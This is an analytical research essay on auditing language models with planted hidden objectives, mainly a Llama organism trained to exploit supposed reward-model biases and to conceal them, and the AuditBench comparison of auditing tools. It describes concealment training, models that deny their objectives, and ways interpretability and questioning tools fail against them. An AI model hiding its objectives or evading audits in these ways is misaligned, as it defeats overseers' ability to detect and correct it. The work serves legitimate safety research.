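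That leaves the concealment stage as the likely cause. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that its effect carried over to forms of questioning it had not covered, but they do not say how. The training pairs may have taught the model to avoid a subject, since the preferred answers stay away from reward models and AI research altogether, while the rejected ones discuss them. A model can satisfy that training by becoming less likely to write about reward models in any voice, including a user's or a narrator's. The user messages the model generated after the concealment stage fit this explanation, because they had become generic questions about its purpose.

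Answers to a set of yes/no questions give some further support. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 22 such questions to the Llama organism and to the original Llama. When asked whether it had an objective to show whatever behaviours it believed reward models rate highly, the organism falsely answered no and the original Llama falsely answered yes. The organism answered no to seven of the eight questions about reward models or scoring. Both models answered yes when asked whether they had a hidden objective. Because the original Llama has none, an auditor can learn little from that answer.

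The persona tests may also miss useful evidence, because the researchers counted only completions that mention reward models. In the example they print from after the concealment stage, the model continues the passage by suggesting that the system adds things it associates with positive user feedback, even where they don't fit. That might bring an auditor who had already noticed the chocolate much closer to the hidden objective. But any language model might make the same guess about a misbehaving chatbot, and checking this would require having the original Llama complete the same passage many times.

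All this makes it hard to compare black-box tools across the two organisms. The fall from 11.4% to nearly zero may not be a failure of the technique, which was the same for both, because the concealment training was different. The Llama organism was trained to resist attacks that work through text, but not to hide its objective from someone reading its activations. This training lowered $p(\text{chat} + B)$, the success rate of auditors with the best black-box tool. If interpretability does better on this model, the advantage will partly reflect how the model was trained.

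The organism is still a fair test, because a developer might well train a real model in a way that suppresses confessions and leaves its internals alone. But a larger advantage for interpretability on Llama than on Claude would not show that the tools had improved. For a cleaner comparison, the same auditors could use the released adapters to investigate the model from before and after concealment training. The change in interpretability's advantage would show how much of it comes from that training.

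### A goal or a list of habits

The original experiment was about a hidden objective, so it matters whether the copy has one. The Llama organism could have learned dozens of separate habits. It could have learned to follow the list in the invented Oxford study like a style guide. Or it could have learned to seek high scores from reward models, in which case it should adopt any behavior it comes to believe they reward. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

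| | Exploits held-out biases from the documents | Exploits a new bias learned from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: separate habits | No | No |
| Prediction: following the study's list | Yes | No |
| Prediction: pleasing reward models | Yes | Yes, more than for other evaluators |
| Result: Claude organism | Yes | Yes, by 11 percentage points |
| Result: Llama organism | Yes | Little or no effect |

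The results on the held-out biases are evidence against the model having learned separate habits. Cooney and colleagues surveyed the evidence that organisms hold the beliefs their builders attribute to them, and rated the same result on the Claude organism among the strongest in the literature. But in both organisms, the invented documents had described the held-out biases. Acting on a preference it had read about required more of the model than repetition, but a model that treats the study as a style guide would do the same.

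The documents may even have made the step easier. In their own experiments, Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI models following the stated preferences out of the documents, because a model could imitate such descriptions without caring what anyone rewards. The Llama organism's output suggests that Anthropic's documents did include them. Before the concealment stage, it called one of its quirks a common trait of AI language models, and a user message it wrote mentioned studies showing that AI models tend to use needless decimal places. If the documents do describe language models this way, Llama could pick up some of the quirks by learning what language models are like.

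A bias that first appears in the prompt is a better test, since no training document covers it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models prefer, say, bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer used bullet points. Control versions attributed the preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Training widened the gap between reward models and the other evaluators by 11 percentage points in the Claude organism. The increase was small in the Llama organism, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

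This is the best reason to doubt that the copy has the same objective. We would also expect it from the second stage of training, which rewarded the model for biases on a fixed list and never for responding to a new one. Alternatively, Llama may be worse at connecting a remark in one article with a question about another, or the concealment stage may have made it avoid anything to do with reward models.

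#### Hoffend's evaluator test

Hoffend, an independent researcher, tested a similar question more directly. Each prompt stated a preference, such as one for historical figures or hedging language, and attributed it to reward models, peer reviewers or general readers. Hoffend sampled 50 answers for each combination of five preferences, three kinds of evaluator and three questions, for a total of 2,250. The model appeared to comply 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for readers. Hoffend found no evidence that the model treats reward models differently, and cautioned that the test concerns stated preferences, not how the model represents its evaluators internally.

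These figures are weak evidence against the goal of pleasing reward models, because the experiment had no condition without a stated preference to show how often answers would have counted as compliant anyway. The published code suggests that this would have happened often. It counts an answer as using bullet points if it has more than three line breaks, and as mentioning a historical figure if it contains the digits "18", so a bread recipe with an oven temperature of 180°C would qualify. It counts any answer containing the word "might" as hedging.

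The totals are suspicious too. The model complied in exactly 600 of 750 answers for reward models and the same number for peer reviewers. Each preference accounts for 150 answers, so the total would be 600 if four detectors fired on every answer and the fifth on none. The code does not print results for each preference, and other combinations could add up to 600. Still, if most detectors always fired or never fired, the test could not have found a difference between evaluators even if there was one.

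Another problem is that the code gives Llama the prompt as plain text, without the markers that show it is answering a user. The organism learned to exploit biases in chats and may behave differently outside them. Even if the detectors were perfect, finding bullet points would not be enough to show a hidden objective, because an ordinary helpful model would also use bullet points if told that readers like them. The experiment needed the original Llama as a comparison, as well as prompts that state no preference.

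#### A stronger test

Even with better measurement, a model that does want to please reward models may respond to other evaluators as well. Højmark and colleagues saw this in organisms they had trained to please a known authority. Implanting a belief about what a single authority preferred shifted behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever authority it was. One organism, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from documents that EU law favours a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns that peer reviewers like bullet points may infer that reward models do too, so equal compliance is weak evidence against the goal. However, the Claude organism did distinguish between evaluators in Anthropic's test, so such inferences don't always hide the difference.

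Their solution was to make the authorities disagree. They fine-tune one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers some feature and another authority prefers its opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies' answers show the feature, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

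A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure usable when rates are close to 0% or 100%. A rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and a rise from 98% to 99.5% also multiplies them by about four, although it is only 1.5 percentage points. On short Python tasks, this method correctly identified which authority each of the three organisms had been trained to please.

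The same design would suit the Llama organism. One copy would learn that reward models like bullet points and users prefer paragraphs, and the other would learn the reverse. A model whose objective is to please reward models should follow their preference in both cases, while one that follows the Oxford list would have no reason to. The original Llama would need the same training for comparison, since the unmodified version of one model that Højmark and colleagues tested already tended to favour the grader.

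#### What the model can report about itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to uncover the hidden objective by asking the organism directly. They trained one adapter across many fine-tuned versions of Llama, each with a known behaviour, so that any of them would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to the Llama organism and asked 100 general questions. The organism reported 2 of the 52 biases without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that had been held out. It never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models.

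This would make sense if there were no such goal to report. But the adapter was trained on models with a single behaviour to describe, so it had little practice in naming a motive behind many behaviours. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that the organism may have the objective but be unable to introspect on it. They point out that the original Llama answered yes to four questions about hidden goals it does not have, so its self-reports are unreliable even without training to conceal.

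The behavioural evidence fits a model that follows the study's list of supposed reward-model preferences at least as well as it fits one that wants to please reward models. An SAE feature that activates on several of the biases suggests some common mechanism, but following a list could produce that too. An auditor who reported that the Llama organism applies a long list of such preferences might therefore be correct, yet would fail under a scoring rule that accepts only the goal of pleasing reward models. The same rule would be easier to defend for the Claude organism, where the evidence for the goal is better.

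## What sparse autoencoders reveal in the Llama copy

The concealment stage trained only what the Llama organism writes, so an auditor has good reason to look at its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues did this when they released the model, and Hoffend later did two independent analyses. All of these analyses used the same public SAE and found features that behave differently where the planted behaviour appears. But the researchers already knew the hidden objective and used it to decide what to examine, so their results are weak evidence about what a blind auditor would find.

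### Goodfire's dictionary and its missing features

Goodfire trained its SAE on activations from layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers. The SAE's dictionary has 65,536 features, and Goodfire reports that 121 are active per token (a word or piece of a word). A 300-token answer therefore produces about 36,000 feature activations, and an auditor needs a rule for choosing which to read.

Auditors also need labels for the features. Goodfire used to offer them through its API, which it deprecated in February 2026. Anyone can still browse the features on Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE*, but that site does not run new text through the model. Auditors have to run the 70-billion-parameter organism themselves to see what a feature does in its answers.

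Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from the version behind its interface, including both features it judged harmful and "dead" ones. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAE had learned from the user chats in its training data. Goodfire says it also removed "toxic" features from the downloadable version, but doesn't say how many. If the share is the same, about 2,300 entries are gone. The file still has exactly $2^{16}$ places, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed entries and left the rest where they were.

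The removed features probably matter little for the Llama organism, whose known biases concern chocolate, decimal places, film recommendations and the like. They would matter more for a model with a hidden behaviour involving violence. The encoder computes each feature separately, so removing one doesn't change the activations of the others. The auditor gets a slightly worse reconstruction of the activation and a list of features with nothing alarming in it. Before arguing that a model is safe because no alarming feature activates, an auditor should ask Goodfire for the removed features, which it offers to safety researchers.

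### How the builders found feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues looked at a single position in each conversation, the token that introduces the assistant's turn. By then the model has read the request but written nothing, so its activations may reflect what it is about to do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier work on the Claude organism had often found reward-model features at this position.

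They ran the fully trained organism on every prompt from the dataset that had taught it to exploit the biases. For each feature $i$, they added up its activation at that token over all prompts $p$:

$$S_i = \sum_p f_i(x_p).$$

They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals, singled out feature 30277, and looked at where it activates in three kinds of text.

| Text | Where feature 30277 activates |
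|---|---|
| The organism's chats | Country populations in brackets, needless decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote, contrasts laid out as lists |
| The invented training documents | Mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of each bias |
| Ordinary chats, read by the original Llama | Mostly technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and technology; also machine learning and AI |

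A single feature activates on film recommendations, on reminders to vote, and on documents describing both as reward-model biases. The two behaviours have little in common as text, so this suggests that the organism links them internally. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it has learned a common mechanism for them.

In the original model, the feature activates mainly on chemistry and technology, and the closest it comes to reinforcement learning is machine learning in general. The introduction to their post describes the feature as related to reinforcement learning, but the analysis does not support that description. The connection comes from what the feature does in the organism, and the people who interpreted this knew what they had planted.

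Adding up activations favours features that are strong at the start of every reply in any chatbot. Goodfire noticed that features for formatting tokens and other repetitive parts of chat data stand apart from the rest, and suggested that this might be because their magnitudes are unusually large. Such features could fill much of the top 20 even if they are unrelated to the planted behaviour. Subtracting the original Llama's total for each feature would remove them and strengthen the case for a common mechanism, but the post does not report those totals.

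The post also illustrates the feature with examples but gives no rates, so a reader cannot tell how often the feature fails to activate when the organism exploits a bias, or how often it activates on text that exploits none. Populations and decimal places resemble technical writing, so a feature for technical content might activate on them in an ordinary model too. To check, one could run the organism's answers through the original Llama and compare the feature's activation on the same words. Any difference would come from the training. To show that the feature helps cause the behaviour, one would have to suppress it and see whether the film recommendations stop.

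### What a blind auditor would make of it

Suppose an auditor has the organism's weights but not its training data, and follows the same procedure with ordinary prompts. The auditor gets 20 features. The label of one suggests that it concerns chemistry and technology, so the auditor has no obvious reason to pursue it.

An auditor would do better to ignore the labels and look at where each feature activates in the organism's own answers. Feature 30277 would activate on populations, decimals and films, and the auditor might conclude that these oddities are related. That would be progress, since connecting the symptoms was the hardest step in the audits of the Claude organism. The auditor would still have to work out what connects them. In the published analysis, that answer comes from the invented documents. An auditor who had those documents could search them for "reward model" and would hardly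 need the feature.

People who know the answer also easily see support for it. Suppose each of the 20 features has a 10% chance of looking relevant to someone who knows the secret, whether or not the feature is relevant. The chance that at least one looks relevant is then $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Researchers could measure this effect by showing the same features to readers who have been told a false secret. For example, a reader told that the organism secretly promotes the chemical industry would see feature 30277 as support.

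Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, but they suggest that SAEs not trained on the organism's data might still be useful in audits. The closest test of that idea is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rerun on the Claude organism, in which an SAE trained on generic text showed only individual biases and did not reliably help. A feature that covers several biases, as 30277 appears to, would be more useful, so the Claude result does not settle whether such an SAE would help in an audit of the Llama copy.

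The choice of layer may also limit what an auditor can find. Goodfire's SAE was trained on layer 50, which is 62.5% of the way through Llama. In the Claude organism, earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the midpoint and none at later layers. If Llama is organised similarly, layer 50 is too late to show this concept, which is the one an auditor most needs, and the SAE can show only the individual habits. Nobody has established that the depths correspond, but an auditor who wanted to look earlier would need an SAE trained on an earlier layer.

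### Hoffend's comparison of concealing and confessing answers

Hoffend tested all the features statistically instead of inspecting a few, using the 3,573 pairs of concealing and confessing answers from the concealment stage. For each answer, Hoffend averaged the layer 50 activations over the tokens and passed the average through the SAE. Hoffend then tested whether each feature's mean value differed between the two sets of answers, and reported that 43 features were reliably more active in the concealing answers.

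With 65,536 tests, many features would appear to differ by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the usual significance level by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}.$$

If there were no real differences, the chance of even one feature passing this threshold would be at most 5%. One of the five examples in the published list of significant features does not pass it.

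| Feature | Mean difference (concealing minus confessing) | $p$-value | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6725 | 0.0122 | $5.28 \times 10^{-30}$ | Yes |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | $7.29 \times 10^{-10}$ | Yes |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | $5.41 \times 10^{-8}$ | Yes |
| 15266 | 0.0056 | $3.95 \times 10^{-7}$ | Yes |
| 4028 | 0.0144 | $4.47 \times 10^{-6}$ | No |

Feature 4028 misses the threshold by a factor of almost six. That may be only a slip in compiling the list, but it is not the only problem with the count of 43. The first write-up describes paired tests, which compare the two answers to each prompt, while its code runs independent tests, which ignore the pairing. Hoffend acknowledges in the follow-up that paired tests would have been more appropriate. The choice matters because the variance of the difference between a concealing answer's value $c$ and a confessing answer's value $r$ is

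$$\operatorname{Var}(c - r) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(r) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(c, r).$$

If a prompt that raises a feature in one answer tends to raise it in the other, the covariance is positive and the independent test gives p-values that are too high. With equal variances, a correlation of about 0.14 would bring feature 4028 below the threshold. A slightly negative correlation would push feature 15266 above it. The code also counts differences in either direction, so some of the 43 features may be more active in confessions. The strongest results would probably remain significant in a proper rerun, but the total could change.

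#### Averaging before encoding

The analysis found only 54 features with a $p$-value below 0.001, including those that passed the stricter threshold. If all 65,536 features had been active and none differed, chance would have produced about 66 such features. So most features must have had nothing to test, presumably because they never activated on the averaged data.

Averaging before encoding would cause exactly this. The toy SAE from the first section shows how. Its third feature, "reward models like this", has the value $\text{ReLU}(1.8x_1 + 2.4x_2 - 10)$. Suppose an answer has four tokens, one with activation (3, 4) and three with activation (3, 0). The feature has the value 5 on the first token and 0 on the others, so its average is 1.25. But if we average the activations first, we get (3, 1), and the feature disappears:

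$$\text{ReLU}(5.4 + 2.4 - 10) = 0.$$

A real answer has hundreds of tokens, so a feature has to be present through much of it to survive the averaging. The method can pick up an answer's general tone, but it would probably miss a signal that appears only at the moment the model steers away from a subject. Hoffend lists this as a limitation. Encoding each token separately and then averaging would fix this.

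The surviving differences are also small. With thousands of answers, even a weak effect can produce a tiny $p$-value. The $p$-value for feature 6725, for example, implies a difference of about 0.27 standard deviations. If the feature's values were normally distributed, which is only a rough approximation for a sparse feature, a randomly chosen concealing answer would score higher than a randomly chosen confessing one about 57% of the time. This feature alone is therefore too weak to determine whether a particular answer is concealing. A combination of features might do better, but the analysis did not test one.

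When Hoffend averaged over whole conversations, the differences vanished. Hoffend interprets this as evidence that the signal is confined to the answer. But averaging could equally have diluted the signal, since both conversations in a pair are identical up to the last answer. Truncation may also explain the result. The published code cuts every text off at 512 tokens, usually a little under 400 words, and the sample conversation that Sheshadri and colleagues print runs to more than 400 words before the final answer begins. If the whole-conversation run used the same limit, it would have left out many of the answers it was supposed to compare.

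### Hiding something, or reading different words

A bigger problem is that the concealing and confessing answers contain different words. Sheshadri and colleagues produced the concealing answers by instructing the model never to mention reward models or studies of AI, and to pass off any quirk as benign. A word search would sort most of the answers correctly, so a feature could distinguish the two kinds without representing any intention to hide.

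The features' top-activating examples support the same conclusion. Feature 6725 responds to stock phrases in which a chatbot describes itself as a language model designed to help. Feature 53054 often responds to answers that open by praising the question. Both patterns are common in evasive answers, but also in honest ones.

When Hoffend measured the model's activations, the model was reading finished answers, without the questions or the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. An earlier stage of the organism had written those answers, in many cases under instructions to conceal. The model itself was not hiding anything during the measurement, so its activations do not necessarily reflect lying.

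*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) documents a similar problem in a smaller Llama model. SAE features separated good reasoning from bad, but most of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. Length, a closed reasoning block and a boxed final answer were enough to recover that separation, and a plain text classifier did as well as the features. Hoffend's pairs need the same text-classifier baseline, which should do very well because the builders sorted the answers by content.

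Hoffend ran a useful control by passing the same answers through the original Llama, which has no planted objective to conceal. In a follow-up, Hoffend repeated the measurement with the adapters from each stage of the organism's training. Together, the two analyses show the following differences between concealing and confessing answers.

| Feature | Original Llama | After the invented documents | After exploitation training | After concealment training |
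|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53054 (praise for the question) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0015 | −0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that features 53054 and 6725, which are associated with deflecting questions, emerge only after concealment training. That seems right if we look only at the organism's three stages, but feature 53054 already showed half of its final difference in the original Llama. The difference disappeared when the model trained on the invented documents and came back, twice as large, at the end. Feature 57634 followed much the same course, although it ended below its original value. This may be because intensive training on plain documents disrupted how Llama normally processes chat answers, and later training on chat answers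 partly restored it.

Feature 33404 is hard to interpret as a sign of hiding. Hoffend suggests that its peak after the document stage may be a crude "hide this" signal. But the organism concealed least at that stage, often confessing when an automated questioner pressed it. The documents may instead have changed how the organism processes text about reward models, which is common in the confessing answers and rare in the others.

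Feature 6725 is the best remaining candidate for something that concealment training added, because its difference is about eight times as large in the finished organism as in the original Llama. But the 3,573 pairs come from the dataset used for that training, which made the concealing answers more likely relative to the confessing ones. One would therefore expect the model to process those particular answers differently, whatever it has learned about hiding. Hoffend found no such differences on the separate dataset for exploitation training, but those answers do not differ in the same stock phrases. Newly written pairs would be a better test because the organism has not trained on them.

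#### Separating intent from wording

To isolate an intention to hide, researchers would have to keep the words the same. They could have both the organism and the original Llama read or write the same sentence, denying that reward models influence their recipes. The denial is false for the organism, at least if it knows what it is doing, and true for the original. The two models would also differ for reasons unrelated to lying, so the comparison needs a second denial that is true for both, such as that they prefer recipes from Portugal. For a feature $f$, the quantity of interest would be

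$$\big[f_{\text{org}}(\text{false denial}) - f_{\text{orig}}(\text{same words})\big] - \big[f_{\text{org}}(\text{true denial}) - f_{\text{orig}}(\text{same words})\big].$$

Averaging this over many topics and phrasings would remove most of the effects of the text and of training in general. The remainder could still reflect the topic of reward models, because the organism was trained on far more text about them than the original model was. Adding true statements about reward models would help control for this.

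There may be no intention to find, since the organism may be unable to introspect on its objective. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 13 other organisms, whose written reasoning showed that they knew about their hidden behaviour. Two existing detectors, one based on activations and the other on output probabilities, had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new activation probe scored 0.65. The three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. Many of the concealing answers in Hoffend's data also came from instructions, so features found there may not apply to an organism that conceals because of its training.

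Even a reliable concealment feature would have limited use in a blind audit, because finding it requires answers labelled as concealing or confessing, and only someone who knows the secret can label them. A developer could use such a feature to monitor for a kind of deception it already understands. An auditor who doesn't know the objective could instead compare the organism with the original Llama on ordinary conversations and look for features that have changed.

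### The blind audit still to be done

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a blind audit of the Llama organism, with or without an SAE. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues give an investigator agent Goodfire's features and labels, but for a different set of organisms. Cooney and colleagues ask the Llama organism only yes/no questions.

The other study that uses the organism's weights is by Shenoy and colleagues, whose introspection adapter got the organism to report 16 of its 52 biases. They knew the biases and counted the reports that matched. They also warn that the adapter has a high rate of false positives and tends to invent behaviours resembling those it was trained on. A blind auditor would therefore have to test each report against the organism's behaviour. That is feasible, since asking for a few recipes is enough to check a claim about chocolate, but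 the count of 16 does not show how much checking it would take. Abhay Sheshadri, Sam Marks and Rowan Wang worked on the study and also helped build the organism, so Hoffend's analyses remain the main examination of its internals by an outsider.

An outsider could run the missing audit with the materials already released. The same agent would investigate the organism many times with chat alone, with the best black-box tool and with the SAE, under a scoring rule fixed in advance. The agent must not already know the planted objective, which is becoming harder to ensure. The Llama organism has the same biases and the same fictitious Oxford study as the Claude one, so a model trained on descriptions of either could recognise the objective from a single recipe for chocolate hummus.

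## AuditBench compares auditing tools on 56 open models

No one has yet run a blind audit on the Llama organism, but Sheshadri and colleagues have run more than 11,000 blind audits on the 56 AuditBench organisms, which are built on the same Llama model. They compared plain chat with 12 additional auditing tools. The three most successful tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on one type of organism, but much less than the best black-box tools did.

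Each of these organisms has a single planted behaviour, such as flattering the user, with no deeper motive, such as pleasing reward models, for an auditor to work out. AuditBench therefore tests the broader claim that auditors find hidden behaviours more often when they can look inside the model. It does not repeat Anthropic's original game, in which interpretability helped mainly by connecting several odd habits to one cause.

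AuditBench isn't independent of Anthropic either. Ten of its eleven authors list an affiliation with the company or its Fellows Program, which funds and mentors safety researchers. One of them, Sam Marks, led the work on the original game. These ties give little reason to doubt the main result, because Anthropic had earlier reported that interpretability was key to winning and had no obvious interest in showing the opposite. But the same group designed the organisms, the tools, the auditor and the scoring, so any blind spot they had could affect all four.

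### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

Some of the 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, self-promotion, and getting peppier as the conversation goes on, can appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One organism gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

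Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. For transcript distillation (TD), they told a Claude model to show the behaviour while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, then trained Llama on the conversations. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which researchers caught PRISM-4 showing the behaviour. During audits, every organism has a system prompt identifying it as PRISM-4.

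When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the suite in March 2026, they reported that at this stage SDF models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and TD models on about 9%. The gap makes sense, because SDF models were trained on thousands of descriptions of their behaviour, while TD models were trained only on examples of it.

The organisms were then adversarially trained not to confess to their hidden behaviours, half with SFT and half with KTO, which suppressed confessions more. Combining the two methods of instilling a behaviour with the two methods of adversarial training gives four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 organisms.

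The low confession rates after this training may slightly understate how often the models confess. Sheshadri and colleagues measured them on prompts and prefilled openings that they describe as unseen in training, but at least seven of the openings also appear in the list they gave to the pipeline that generated the training data. All the organisms still show their behaviours more than the original Llama does. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not adjust the four versions to show a behaviour equally strongly, which makes the training methods harder to compare.

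#### A bug in the KTO models

The first KTO models learned to finish an answer and then invent the user's reply, because on average 11.2% of their training examples had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the auditor's transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found invented replies in about a fifth of them, nearly all from KTO models. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, 66.3% of responses contained one. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the figure was 0.6%, and on inspection those few cases were false alarms.

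User persona sampling also makes a model invent user messages, to reveal what it knows. The defect may therefore have given auditors who were only chatting some of that tool's benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues reran all their experiments on the corrected models, and the results below come from those reruns. They differ somewhat from the figures in the March announcement, where plain chat scored about 37%.

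### The auditor and its tools

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, running as a minimal investigator agent different from the one in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeds if another Claude model judges any of the guesses right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each organism, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

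The auditing agent gets ten guesses, which makes the test lenient. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement, who had talked to them, gave this as one reason plain chat does so well against models trained not to confess. An agent that had never interacted with the model might sometimes succeed by listing flattery, deference and a few other common chatbot faults. The paper doesn't test this, so the absolute success rates are hard to interpret. The differences between tools are more informative because every tool gets the same ten guesses.

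The agent can always chat with the organism and add to the organism's system prompt. In most conditions, the agent also gets one extra tool. The simplest black-box tools let it prefill the organism's answer, sample the user's next message, or have the organism continue raw text. Each of these also has a scaffolded version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts at a time and the agent can suggest what to explore.

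Another black-box condition uses Petri, an automated auditor that expands short instructions into long conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues first ran Petri's 106 default instructions on each organism, then let the agent read the 50 most suspicious transcripts and their summaries.

Two of the five white-box tools are forms of steering, which show the agent a normal answer and a steered one side by side. The other three are SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in plain language). Sheshadri and colleagues ran these three on 50 fixed questions. Unlike with the scaffolded tools, the agent can only read the resulting report, so it can't, for example, apply an SAE to a strange answer it has just received.

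### Scaffolded questioning did best

| Tool added to chat | Type | Success rate over all 56 organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None (plain chat) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
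| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |
| SAEs, logit lens | White-box | Little benefit on any type of organism |

The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a form of steering that imitates the effect of a prefilled confession. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but both performed much worse overall than the scaffolded tools.

With 896 runs per tool, the difference between two success rates in the table has a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points. The differences of 0.5 to 1 point between plain chat and the unscaffolded tools could therefore easily be noise, but the scaffolded tools' lead is far too large to be noise. The standard error covers only random variation between runs, not the choice of behaviours. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and another set of 14 might favour other tools.

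The average also hides a sharp split between SDF and TD organisms. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on SDF models with SFT adversarial training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Since its overall rate is the mean over four equal groups, its average on the TD models must be

$$\frac{4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6}{2} \approx 31\%,$$

which is about what plain chat achieves there. Nearly all of its lead comes from SDF models.

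These models learned their behaviour from plain documents about PRISM-4. Scaffolded text completion gives them openings to continue, such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", so they may write more of the documents they were trained on. In Anthropic's audits of the Claude organism, the SAE that worked had been trained on the invented documents, and reading its features was partly a search of the training data. The winning black-box tool in AuditBench seems to have a similar advantage. It extracts the training data from the model instead of from a feature dictionary, and an outside auditor could use it because it needs no access to the data. But it may be much less effective on a model that learned its behaviour in some other way.

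User sampling, a black-box tool, can also succeed on a TD model. With plain chat, the agent rarely discovered that one organism favours Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the SDF version and 14 of 16 on the TD version, both with SFT adversarial training. The organism wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the organism treated researchers from different companies.

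The result on the TD version is surprising because the training that planted the behaviour penalised errors only in the assistant's messages. The organism apparently learned something about who its users were without being trained to write their messages.

### Where white-box tools helped

| Planting, then adversarial training | Average of the five white-box tools, relative to plain chat | Scaffolded text completion |
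|---|---|---|
| SDF, then SFT | +6.7 points (46.9% against 40.2%) | 86.6% |
| SDF, then KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| TD, then SFT | Less than 1 point apart | About 31% over both TD groups |
| TD, then KTO | −3.8 points | About 31% over both TD groups |

On the SDF models with SFT, the average white-box tool scores 6.7 points above plain chat ($\Delta_{\text{chat}}$) and about 40 points below the best black-box tool ($\Delta_{\text{best}}$). The white-box tools gave the agent information it wasn't getting from chat, but an auditor with a choice of tools would have had little reason to use them here.

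The evidence for both the gain and the losses is fairly weak. Each group has only 14 organisms, so plain chat has 224 runs per group, and the standard error of these differences is up to 3.6 points. At 3.6 points per standard error, the gain is a little under two standard errors and the losses are about one.

The five-tool average is also misleading because honesty steering did so badly. On the SDF models with SFT, it scored 11 points below plain chat, while the other four tools averaged about 51%, or 11 points above plain chat. In the other three groups, honesty steering must have scored about 14 points below plain chat on average to produce its overall rate of 22.3%. That is enough to account for the white-box tools' whole deficit in those groups, so the other four tools together did about as well as plain chat.

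Without honesty steering, the interpretability tools look better than the table suggests. They helped on the easiest organisms and on balance did no harm elsewhere. But excluding the worst tool after seeing the scores would raise any average, and the higher average is still 35 points below scaffolded text completion.

Some of the gain on the easiest organisms could also come from tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 organisms covering six behaviours, all with SFT adversarial training, and then included these organisms in the final results. So six of the 14 organisms in the group where white-box tools helped had been used for tuning, while none of the KTO models had. The effect is probably modest, because they mostly adjusted a few thresholds and steering strengths, and they also tuned the tools on TD models with SFT, which showed no gain.

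The choice of tool hardly mattered for the hardest organisms, TD models with KTO. Nine of the 12 tools scored below plain chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate was 22.2%, compared with 51.3% on SDF models with SFT. If faults in real models are as well hidden as they are in these, AuditBench gives little reason to expect any of its tools to find them.

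#### Why training against questions might blind a white-box tool

On the SDF models, white-box tools helped after SFT but not after KTO. One might have expected KTO to favour white-box tools because, like the Llama organism's concealment stage, it trains a model's answers and not its activations. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, a small test from May 2026, gives similar evidence for natural language autoencoders. With one method of choosing which activations to describe, a classifier's success at naming the behaviour fell from 40% without adversarial training to zero after KTO.

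The fixed questions may be part of the explanation. The SAE, logit lens and oracle reports come from questions such as what the model hopes nobody will ask or what a lie detector would reveal, which closely resemble the attacks used in adversarial training. A model that has learned to answer them with generic remarks may no longer represent its planted behaviour while reading them, so the tools would have nothing to detect.

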